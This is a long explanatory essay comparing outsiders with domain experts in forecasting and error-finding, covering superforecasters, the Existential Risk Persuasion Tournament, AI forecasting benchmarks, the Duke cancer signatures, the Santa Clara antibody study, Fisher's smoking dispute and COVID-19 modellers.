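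*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb, reviewed all the studies they could find that compared forecasters with experts. They pointed out that the Good Judgment Project also ran its own prediction market, which did about as well as the analysts' market. The simple average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. In the Institute for Progress's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), Leech and Yagudin put the amateurs' advantage in a like-for-like comparison at 10 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

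Leech and Yagudin's review originally said that superforecasters had beaten the analysts. They corrected it after readers objected that the poll had also included thousands of ordinary forecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, then published a clarification by two of its executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler. They confirmed that the poll included both groups and that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They also admitted that imprecise wording on the company's website had added to the confusion. They don't know what Ignatius saw, but fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared, so he may have been using the previous year's results.

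The company still thinks that superforecasters would have won. In the following season it had a market made up only of superforecasters, which was about as accurate as the mixed poll that had beaten the analysts' market the year before. The executives treat this as the closest available substitute for a direct comparison. Atanasov and colleagues' figures also support the company's view, because superforecasters' markets were 20 per cent more accurate than ordinary ones. But both arguments compare the best 2 per cent of one group with the whole of another. A fair comparison would need analysts who had also come out on top in several seasons of forecasting, and nobody chose the analysts that way.

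It is also uncertain how expert the analysts were on the questions they answered. Christian Ruhl, commenting on Leech and Yagudin's review, noted that analysts tend to specialise while the tournament covered the whole world, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been trading on the price of the rouble. The market also may not have reflected the judgments in the analysts' written reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018) found that the market was more accurate than those reports, but reports rarely contain probabilities, so five other analysts had to infer them. Mandel disputed the conclusion in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (2019). He noted that the scores these five earned for the reports had a correlation of 0.98 with the scores of their own personal forecasts, so the study may have measured the interpreters' skill.

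Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, is famous for showing that experts predicted no better than "dilettantes". But Leech found that the dilettantes also had doctorates and were forecasting outside their own area. The undergraduates Tetlock tested did far worse than either group. So the book shows that specialists gained little from forecasting about their own region, but not that an intelligent amateur could replace them.

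The weaker version of the 30 per cent claim is still impressive. Averaged over many questions, properly combined forecasts from volunteers using public information were at least as accurate as those from a market of professionals with access to secrets. But on some questions the secrets matter a great deal. American intelligence agencies were calling the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high". Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not put the chance of an invasion above 50 per cent until mid-February, and on 18 February they gave only a 15 per cent chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv.

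### Forecasting disease outbreaks

Infectious disease is a cleaner test than world politics because the experts are easier to identify. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that ran from January 2019 to March 2020, with 562 participants and 61 questions about 19 diseases, such as how many American states would report high levels of flu. Just over half of the participants were public-health professionals, and another 15 per cent worked elsewhere in health. The organisers also invited 132 people with good records on Hypermind, a commercial forecasting platform, of whom only 11 had any professional background in health.

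Seven of the ten best forecasters worked in health, close to the 69 per cent of all participants who did. Five of the ten came from Hypermind, whose members made up only 23 per cent of participants. The winner was one of the five people who were both public-health professionals and Hypermind forecasters. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that a record of accurate forecasting predicted success better than a job in health did, and that having both was better still.

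Combining the forecasts made more difference than either general forecasting skill or subject expertise. On the 54 questions that the Hypermind group could answer from the start, the median participant scored 0.465 (lower is better), no better than giving every possible answer the same probability. The combined forecast scored 0.245 and beat every individual in the contest.

An unpublished extension of the paper compares a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of health professionals, which the published version does not. Leech and Yagudin describe it as the only study they found that compared crowd with crowd. The experienced forecasters had an advantage of about 3 per cent, and the experts who were also experienced forecasters did best. The health professionals had chosen to enter a forecasting contest, so they were probably better at forecasting than most of their colleagues, and the result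 may understate experienced forecasters' advantage over typical health professionals. Bosse (2024) similarly found no strong difference between self-described experts and other participants in a British contest to predict the course of COVID-19.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest direct comparison was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run between June and October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works. Its 169 participants, whom the institute counts as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, forecast threats to humanity from artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages of discussion, and the organisers rewarded them for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

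Most of the 172 questions concern the distant future, but 38 had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own domain were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. As in the disease contest, combining forecasts helped a lot, with the median of the participants' answers improving accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the gap between the best and worst groups.

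Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts did better than either of two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. Even the combined forecasts did no better than the trend rule. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Simple rules are hard to improve on for such questions, so the two groups may have tied partly because neither had much room to show its skill.

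Despite the overall tie, there were also opposite errors on particular subjects. Four of the questions asked how soon AI systems would reach certain scores or win certain prizes. Three of these concerned standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

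| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Experts' divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Experts and superforecasters both expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On climate technology the experts were further off, because they again expected faster change than the superforecasters did. The experts predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts also underestimated the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity by more than the superforecasters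 did. It seems that specialists expected their own technologies to advance quickly while superforecasters leaned towards the status quo, and that which group was more accurate depended on the technology.

The olympiad question shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Treated as a yes-or-no question, it gives the superforecasters a Brier score of (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 and the experts (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835. Lower is better, and both scores are very poor, since an answer of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. If the question is one of 38, the difference of 0.12 changes the gap between the groups' average scores by only about 0.003.

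The likelihood ratio divides one group's forecast by the other's. The experts gave the actual outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent, a ratio of 3.7. Someone who had trusted the two views equally beforehand should now favour the experts' view of this question by 3.7 to 1, or 79 per cent to 21 per cent. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1, but that exaggerates the evidence because the four results are not independent. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI research would have got all four wrong. Even so, the groups differed about AI far more than a reader could tell from their average accuracy scores.

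Neither measure suits every purpose. The likelihood ratio sets no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, so one careless answer of zero can outweigh years of good forecasting. But it does reflect the difference between a 2 per cent and a 9 per cent chance, which may determine whether something is worth preparing for.

### From short questions to catastrophe

The two groups were much further apart on the long-run questions. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe (the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years) by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the chance of human extinction at 6 per cent. The median superforecaster said 9 per cent and 1 per cent. They disagreed least about nuclear war and most about AI. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38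 per cent among superforecasters.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of argument, despite the incentives to persuade. Participants who later discussed the tournament online gave reasons such as hard-to-follow notes, replies that could take more than a week, and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

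One argument for trusting superforecasters' low estimates over those of experts is that only the superforecasters have shown that they can forecast. The institute tested part of this argument by checking whether the tournament participants who did best on the 38 short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risks such as extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

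This does not prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to catastrophe. There were only thirty-eight questions, and nearly all the participants were good forecasters, which makes a real relationship harder to detect. But anyone who uses the track record to choose between 0.38 per cent and 3 per cent needs evidence that accuracy on short-term questions goes with one of those answers, and the data contain none. The best forecasters also disagree with each other, so deferring to them does not settle the question. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that Samotsvety, a small group with an excellent record, gives higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster.

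The test is also limited because people who are worried about AI and people who are not largely agreed about the next few years, even when they disagreed about the end of the century. Events up to 2030 therefore can't do much to show which side is right.

The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions very different from human extinction. IARPA chose questions that closed within months, often had many precedents, and had sensible answers between 10 and 90 per cent. Human extinction has no precedent, and any reasonable estimate of its probability is probably well outside that range. The Brier score is nearly useless for such small probabilities. If the true chance were 3 per cent, as the experts estimated, a forecaster who said 0.38 per cent would score only about 0.0007 points worse on average than one who said 3 per cent. Telling the two estimates apart by results would take something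 like a hundred independent questions of the same kind. About three of the hundred events would happen if the experts were right, and probably none or one if the superforecasters were right.

The experts' estimates are also open to doubt. The experts had no record of forecasting extinction either, and there are reasons to think the sample leaned towards pessimism. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. The format presumably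 affects experts and superforecasters less, but the institute did not test this.

A superforecaster's record is therefore strong evidence for their forecast of whether a ceasefire will last until the summer, but much weaker evidence for their forecast of whether humanity will last until 2100. Some forecasting habits, such as looking for comparison classes and distrusting a detailed story, can still help them find a weak step in an argument for doom. But turning that criticism into a probability requires judging how AI, or a virus, is likely to develop, and their general record is little evidence that they can do this well. Their results on the four AI questions count somewhat against them, though forecasting a school mathematics contest is very different from forecasting extinction. The next large group of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then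 affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

### Forecasters without a home field

AI systems have recently joined these contests as extreme generalists, with no career in any subject. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that keeps generating new questions about future events, so that a model cannot have seen the answers in its training data. Half are dataset questions, which the benchmark builds automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events.

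In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute noted that its superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so it used a statistical adjustment to compare results across different sets of questions. It planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn.

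Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected to comparing new models with a two-year-old human score, and pointed out that one model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the price from the original platform, so a system can look skilful by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, measured this effect on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none was demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The two that came closest to beating it were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also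 seen the price. The objection therefore weakens the evidence of skill for most of the models, but it applies to both sides of the comparison that made the news.

A Metaculus tournament in the first months of 2026 avoided part of the problem by hiding its professional forecasters' answers from the bots. On 99 questions, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points per question, which was not statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals still did better as individuals, taking nine of the top ten places. Two quite different tests suggest that the best systems are now close to the best human generalists on short-term questions.

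These systems help show what general forecasting skill consists of. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards anything irrelevant or out of date, and combines the forecasts of several models. Superforecasters do much the same by hand. Following this procedure requires being able to look the subject up, but not a background in it. The systems have also learned from text about nearly every field, so they are better described as having a little local knowledge of everything than as having none.

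Tournament questions suit this way of working because organisers need a published source to settle each answer, and a subject with a good published source usually has plenty of other public information. Sell and colleagues noticed that their forecasters seemed to do better on diseases with reliable, frequently updated case counts and a lot of press coverage. They found only a few countries and regions that published such figures on time, so they had to leave out many of the outbreaks where a forecast would have been most useful. For those outbreaks, a health official would still have to ask someone who knew the local clinics and how many cases they were likely to miss.

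## Statisticians who correct research in other fields

Someone who doesn't know a field can sometimes find a mistake in one of its papers using only division. Nick Brown and James Heathers showed how in *The GRIM Test*. Suppose a psychologist reports that 28 people rated their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and that the mean was 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number. If the total is 145, the mean is 145/28, which rounds to 5.18. If the total is 146, the mean rounds to 5.21. No whole-number total gives 5.19, so the report contains an error.

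GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". The possible means of *n* whole-number answers are 1/*n* apart, so with 28 answers, a mean reported to two decimal places can have only 28 of the 100 possible endings. The test would therefore catch about 72 per cent of randomly mistyped means. With 100 or more answers it catches nothing, because every ending is possible.

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals and found 71 that they could test. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible mean, and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received it for nine, all of which had at least one reporting error. According to Allard, Jordan Anaya then extended the test to standard deviations, and his version turned up many impossible results, most notably in the investigation of Brian Wansink, a Cornell researcher who studied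 eating habits.

Using the test requires a little knowledge of the field. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the mean could be 140/27, which rounds to 5.19. If each rating was the average of three questions, there were 84 answers, and 436/84 also rounds to 5.19. A psychologist might think of these possibilities sooner than an outsider would, but a well-written paper gives enough detail for anyone to rule them out. The larger limitation is that an impossible mean doesn't show which number is wrong, or whether the paper's conclusion would still hold after a correction.

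### The Duke cancer signatures

Tracing an error to its source can take much longer. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, reconstructed a series of analyses from Duke University that had already begun to influence the treatment of cancer patients. In 2006 Anil Potti and his colleagues had announced a way to predict which chemotherapy would work for which patient. For each drug, they compared laboratory lines of cancer cells that were sensitive to it with lines that were resistant, and picked out the genes whose activity differed most. They then looked for the same pattern in patients' tumours. *Discover* magazine listed the method among the top six genetics stories of the year.

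Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes worked at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, where several research groups wanted to use the method. They checked the raw data and found ordinary mistakes. For the drug doxorubicin, the Duke paper described a test on 23 sensitive patients and 99 resistant ones, but the public dataset it cited had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant. Somebody seemed to have swapped the labels. Doctors relying on predictions made with swapped labels would give the drug to the patients it was least likely to help.

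The test data that the Duke team later posted also contained duplicates. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, labeled sensitive once and resistant three times.

For another drug, cisplatin, the published list of genes was off by one row, so most entries named the neighbour of the gene that the software had picked. After Baggerly and Coombes shifted the list, they could match 41 of its 45 entries. The Duke researchers had singled out the other four as evidence that the result made biological sense. Two of those four could not have come from the data, because the chips used in the experiment didn't measure them. The main figure in a later paper, on the drug temozolomide, was the cisplatin figure.

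Very little of this required advanced statistics. Baggerly and Coombes had seen shifted rows and swapped labels in other laboratories' work and knew to look for them. They were also familiar with cancer research, since they worked in a cancer hospital's bioinformatics department, but they still needed help at one point. The Duke team had a signature for cyclophosphamide, a drug that does nothing to cells in a dish because the body must first convert it to its active form. Baggerly and Coombes thank a colleague, Aron Eklund, for comments about such drugs.

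They also claimed that the method would not work even if carried out correctly. The errors alone could not prove this, because a flawed analysis can still rest on a good idea. So they ran the procedure without the mistakes, and their predictions were no better than chance.

Baggerly, Coombes and their colleague Jing Wang published their first criticisms in *Nature Medicine* in 2007, but the response was slow. Potti and his senior colleague Joseph Nevins replied that the approach was "reproducible and robust". The journal published two corrections, and the second came with a replacement list of 95 samples, 15 of which were duplicates. In 2009 a trial was still using the predictions to choose between pemetrexed and cisplatin for lung-cancer patients, although the labels for pemetrexed were also reversed.

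Duke suspended its trials that autumn and restarted them early in 2010 after an outside review. It stopped them again in July, when a trade newsletter, *The Cancer Letter*, reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar, and closed them for good later that year. Anyone with the files and enough patience could have confirmed the errors in 2007, but the university seems to have found a false claim on a CV easier to act on than a shifted spreadsheet. *Nature Medicine* retracted the original paper in January 2011, more than three years after the first published criticism.

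### Fifty positive tests

In April 2020 a Stanford-led team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. Fifty tests, or 1.5 per cent, were positive. After adjusting for test errors and for differences between the volunteers and the county's population, the team estimated that between 2.49 and 4.16 per cent of residents had been infected, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. The estimate attracted a lot of attention because, for a given number of deaths, more infections mean a less deadly virus.

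Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, pointed to the test's specificity, the share of uninfected people who correctly test negative. If it was 98.5 per cent, about 50 of 3,330 uninfected people would test positive by mistake, so all the positives could have been false. The Stanford Daily notes that 98.5 per cent was within the margin of error of the trials used to validate the test. Gelman told the newspaper that the true rate was obviously above zero, but that "the data are consistent with zero".

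The adjustment is simple enough to do by hand. Sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive. If a fraction *p* of the people tested have been infected, then

share of positive tests = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

*Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* uses estimates of 81.8 per cent for sensitivity and 99.5 per cent for specificity, with a plausible range for specificity of 98.8 to 99.8 per cent. Solving the equation for *p* gives these results:

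| Specificity | False positives expected if nobody was infected | Share infected, given 50 positives |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 50 | 0.0% |
| 98.8% | 40 | 0.4% |
| 99.5% | 17 | 1.2% |
| 99.8% | 7 | 1.6% |

Lowering the test's specificity by one percentage point reduces the estimated infection rate from 1.2 per cent to zero. If a third of the county had been infected, the same change would hardly have mattered. For any rare disease, it is important to know how often the test is wrong about healthy people.

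The survey had a second weakness that could not be found by arithmetic alone. Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2020) pointed out that the researchers had recruited volunteers through Facebook advertisements when COVID-19 tests were hard to get, so people who suspected they had been ill had an extra reason to volunteer. Gelman and Bob Carpenter worked out a method that allows for uncertainty about the test, which Gelman introduced in *OK, here's a hierarchical Bayesian analysis for the Santa Clara study* (2020). They warned that any statistical correction for this kind of self-selection requires strong assumptions.

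The Stanford team's revised version, issued within weeks, estimated that 1.2 per cent of residents had been infected, or 2.8 per cent (range 1.3 to 4.7) after weighting the sample to match the county's population. Gelman and Carpenter thought the new ranges were still much too narrow, according to Chance's *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic*. Bennett and Steyvers (2020), in *A Re-Analysis of Bendavid et al*, put the rate between 0.27 and 3.21 per cent. At the study's own ratio of infections to confirmed cases, the bottom of their range means about five infections for every confirmed case, and 1.2 per cent means about 24. The data couldn't support a figure of 50 to 85 infections per confirmed case, although the broader claim that official counts missed most infections could easily have been true.

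The critics also couldn't say what the right figure was. Other researchers tested blood samples from the San Francisco Bay Area at about the same time. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* reports antibodies in one of 387 hospital patients (0.26 per cent) and one of 1,000 blood donors (0.1 per cent). These results suggest a low figure, but patients and blood donors aren't random samples of the public either.

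The survey contained errors despite its team's statistical expertise, so skill at finding mistakes in other people's work evidently doesn't protect a researcher from making them. John Ioannidis, who co-wrote it, is famous for a 2005 paper arguing that most published research findings are false. He had also led a study, which Baggerly and Coombes cite, that found 10 of 18 papers in *Nature Genetics* impossible to reproduce even in principle.

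The dispute became personal. Derysh (2020), in *Scientists feud over hyped Stanford coronavirus antibody study*, reported Gelman's view that the authors "owe us all an apology". Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair* defended Ioannidis against suggestions that politics or an airline founder's donation had influenced him. Readers could judge the objection about specificity without settling any of that, because its arithmetic (1.5 per cent of 3,330 is 50) didn't depend on who paid for the tests.

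### Fisher on smoking

Ronald Fisher was better qualified than any of these critics. He had done more than anyone to create modern statistics, including the theory of the randomised experiment, and had helped found population genetics. In the 1950s he used both kinds of expertise to dispute the claim that cigarettes cause lung cancer.

Fisher's *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958) begins with the sound point that if A and B occur together, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both. An experimenter who assigns A at random rules out the last two possibilities, because chance alone determines who gets A. Nobody could do this with smoking, because it would mean forbidding a thousand teenagers to smoke and forcing another thousand to smoke thirty cigarettes a day. The evidence came from surveys instead. Fisher had read that nineteen investigations agreed, but he thought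 that repeating the same kind of survey could not remove a flaw they all shared.

He proposed two other explanations. One was that the early stages of lung cancer cause a mild irritation, which people soothe by smoking. The other, which he preferred, was that some people have genes that make them more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Different inbred strains of mice get different cancers at different rates, so he thought it reasonable to expect the same of smokers and non-smokers if they also differed genetically.

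Fisher also pointed out that in the first large British survey, by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, the lung-cancer patients were less likely than the other patients to say they inhaled. Doll and Hill thought the patients had probably misunderstood the question, and left it out of their later survey of British doctors, which about 40,000 answered. Fisher was right to complain about the omission, since doctors would have understood the question.

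Fisher's comparison of men and women was also weaker evidence than he realised. He noted that lung cancer was increasing faster among men, although smoking had increased more among women. But lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts to smoke, and women had taken up cigarettes later than men. Women's death rate from lung cancer rose steeply in the decades after he wrote. Fisher knew how to reason about such a comparison but did not allow for the delay, even though he supposed elsewhere in the essay that the disease took fifteen years to develop.

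### The reply from Cornfield and colleagues

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues published the most important answer a year later, in *Smoking and lung cancer*. Jerome Cornfield, a statistician in the American government's health service, had studied history at university and had no degree in statistics, so his formal qualifications were much weaker than Fisher's. His co-authors included Cuyler Hammond, who ran the American Cancer Society's survey of smokers, and Ernst Wynder, who had carried out one of the first large studies of smoking and lung cancer.

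They granted that a gene like Fisher's might exist and asked how strong its connection with smoking would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless, people without the gene have a lung-cancer risk of *r*, and the gene adds an extra risk *d*. If a share *s* of smokers and a smaller share *t* of non-smokers have the gene, then

smokers' risk ÷ non-smokers' risk = (*r* + *sd*) ÷ (*r* + *td*) ≤ *s* ÷ *t*.

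The inequality holds because adding the same amount, *r*, to both parts of a ratio greater than one brings it closer to one. Smokers were dying of lung cancer at about nine times the rate of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. This is impossible if more than a ninth of non-smokers have the gene, because more than 100 per cent of smokers would then need to have it.

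Even a ninefold difference is enough only if people without the gene never get lung cancer. Suppose instead that the gene multiplies the risk by 20, and that 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have it. The smokers' death rate would then be (1 + 0.9 × 19) ÷ (1 + 0.1 × 19), or about 6.2 times the non-smokers'. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) gives heavy smokers' risk as about sixty times that of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be about sixty times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers.

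Later work has made Fisher's explanation look even less likely. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) uses a survey that found a ratio of 10.73 and considers a hidden factor linked that strongly to both smoking and cancer. Smokers would still have nearly twice the risk after allowing for it. Geneticists eventually found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and lung cancer, much as Fisher had guessed. But Zhang and Small (2026) point out in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* that people with two copies have only about 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer at a given level of smoking.

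Cornfield and colleagues answered several other objections. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, had suggested that the non-smokers who joined long-term studies might have been unusually healthy already. If so, the gap in death rates should have narrowed as the years passed, but it widened. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* attributes the rejection of Fisher's genetic hypothesis in the 1950s mainly to the rapid rise of lung cancer over a few decades, during which smoking had become widespread. A population's genes don't change that quickly. A study of identical twins in which only one twin smoked would have been a more direct test, but researchers did not publish one until 1996.

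Zwahlen thinks that Cornfield and colleagues could not truly refute every objection. They took each kind of evidence and asked how well the rival explanations accounted for it. Smoking accounted for nearly all of it, while Fisher's supporters would have needed a different excuse each time.

### Finding an error and settling the question

Fisher was right that surveys of smokers can't by themselves rule out a common cause. *Skepticism, statistical methods, and the cigarette* (2004) records that a substantial number of senior biostatisticians and epidemiologists also had doubts about the evidence in the early 1950s. If Fisher had made only that criticism, his expertise in statistics would have been enough, just as Gelman's was enough to show that fifty positive tests could not support the Santa Clara estimate.

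But Fisher also judged how likely the alternatives were. "I think it is more likely that a common cause supplies the explanation," he wrote, though he added that he had not proved it. A flaw in the argument that smoking causes lung cancer was not evidence for a genetic cause. To compare the two explanations, he needed to weigh everything that doctors and epidemiologists had found, including the trend over time, long-term studies and animal experiments. His expertise in genetics probably made his judgment worse, because it helped him think of a genetic cause and made that cause seem more plausible than the evidence did, much as the students in the tumour experiments reused a plan that had suited the fortress.

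Fisher also objected to the health campaign against smoking. He thought it rational for someone who didn't care much about smoking to give it up as insurance, but wrong to "plant fear in the minds of perhaps a hundred million smokers" without certainty. That is a policy judgment, and the theory of experiments doesn't determine how much certainty a warning requires. The campaign would cause needless worry and deprive some people of a pleasure if Fisher was right, but delaying it would lead to deaths if he was wrong. By his standard, no health authority could have warned people about smoking, since nobody could run the experiment.

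Some of the reasons for Fisher's mistake may have been personal. In *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), Gelman summarises the explanations of Paul Stolley, an epidemiologist: Fisher smoked, disliked the campaign, and never organised a study to follow up his own hypothesis. The last explanation is the most useful to an onlooker, who can check it without guessing at anyone's motives. Baggerly and Coombes, by contrast, tested the Duke method themselves before they said it would not work.

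The biostatistician Irwin Bross wanted to turn this difference into a rule. In a 1960 article, written during the debate about smoking, he proposed that critics should have to show that their alternative explanation is tenable. In *Learning from and responding to statistical criticism*, Gelman (2017) thinks this is too much to ask of critics. Before a paper appears, journals encourage reviewers to raise possible problems and expect the authors to deal with them. After publication, he says, the burden moves to the critic, even though the problem is the same.

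Gelman seems right about critics who only ask people to withdraw or check a result. Bross's rule would have required Brown and Heathers to explain where an impossible mean came from before reporting it. The rule makes more sense for a critic who wants people to believe an alternative explanation or act on it, as Fisher did.

Cornfield's method shows how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain an association, but statistics can't determine whether such a factor could exist. Someone who knows the subject has to judge that. *The impossible confounder* applies the same reasoning to the idea that a hidden difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people explains the apparent effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines. Whether its argument succeeds depends on what is known about who gets vaccinated and who falls ill.

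Zhang and Small show how this judgment can go wrong, using the vitamin C study by Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling. The study compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took the vitamin with 1,000 similar patients who didn't. Those who took it lived for about 210 days on average, and the others for about 50. Even after allowing for chance, a hidden difference between the groups would have to account for about 100 days of survival to explain the result. A statistician might well find a difference that large implausible, but William DeWys, who ran the clinical investigations branch of the National Cancer Institute's therapy programme, found evidence of one. The doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier in the course of their disease, so the count of their remaining days had started sooner.

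## Outside modellers in the COVID-19 pandemic

Andrew Gelman could show that the Santa Clara survey didn't support its estimate without knowing the true figure. But people who forecast COVID-19 deaths in 2020 had to commit to a number, and within weeks anyone could see how close it was. Some of them had never worked on infectious disease, including Youyang Gu, a data scientist in his twenties whose forecasts ranked with the best, and Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate who wrongly announced that the American epidemic was about to end.

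### How an epidemic model works

The basic model divides a population of *N* people into compartments: *S* people are susceptible, *I* are infected, and the rest have recovered or died. Each day,

new infections = β × *I* × *S* ÷ *N*

recoveries and deaths = γ × *I*.

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect each day if everyone were susceptible, and 1/γ is the number of days that person stays infectious. Their product, β/γ, is the basic reproduction number, which is how many people each case infects at the start. The number each case infects falls as people become immune or avoid each other. The epidemic grows while that number is above one and shrinks when it is below one. A common variant called SEIR, which Quanquan Gu (2020) sets out in *Epidemic Model Guided Machine Learning for COVID-19 Forecasts*, adds an "exposed" compartment for people who have caught the virus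 but can't yet pass it on.

Suppose people are infectious for seven days and each infects 2.5 others. In the basic model, infections then double about every three days. If a lockdown cuts the reproduction number from 2.5 to 0.8, they halve only about every 24 days, so the epidemic rises steeply and falls slowly. Without any change in behaviour, the epidemic would begin to shrink once 60 per cent of people had been infected (the herd immunity threshold), because each case would then cause 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 new one.

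A curve fitted to past deaths does not include how many people are immune or how much contact they have with each other. Deaths may be falling because most people are immune or because most are staying at home, and the two cases can look the same on a chart. When people go out again, another large wave is likely only in the second case.

Several of the people who built this field came from the physical sciences. William Kermack, who published the classic version of the model in 1927 with the physician Anderson McKendrick, was a chemist. Robert May trained as a theoretical physicist and moved into ecology around 1970. He studied animal populations for years before he and the zoologist Roy Anderson began their influential work on infectious disease, whereas the newcomers of 2020 had only a few weeks to prepare.

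### Levitt's curve

Levitt, a structural biologist at Stanford, shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computer models of large molecules. He noticed that in many outbreaks the growth rate of total deaths fell by a roughly constant proportion each day. If this pattern continues, total deaths will end up at *e*^(*gU*) times their present level, where *g* is the fraction by which they are now growing each day and *U* is the time constant, in days, with which that growth rate shrinks. With growth of 1 per cent a day and a time constant of three weeks, the final total will be about 23 per cent higher than the present one.

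The method is quick and needs very little data, but it assumes that the growth rate will keep falling. The formula has no term for people meeting again after a lockdown.

On 25 July 2020 Levitt tweeted that COVID-19 in the United States would be "done in 4 weeks", with fewer than 170,000 reported deaths. To his credit, he also said that the test would be whether deaths from all causes were back at their normal level. When UnHerd interviewed him after the date had passed, he said that the country normally had about 55,000 deaths a week and was still about 5,000 above that. The reported COVID-19 death total also went well past 170,000. On 3 September the CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020) projected that it would reach between 200,000 and 211,000 by 26 September.

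Levitt conceded that the prediction had "fared less well than I hoped" and that he should have given a range. But a range would not have corrected the assumption behind the prediction. In the same interview he said he didn't expect a winter wave "of any substance", but the winter wave was very large. When he told viewers that there was nothing left to be frightened of, he was giving advice as well as a forecast.

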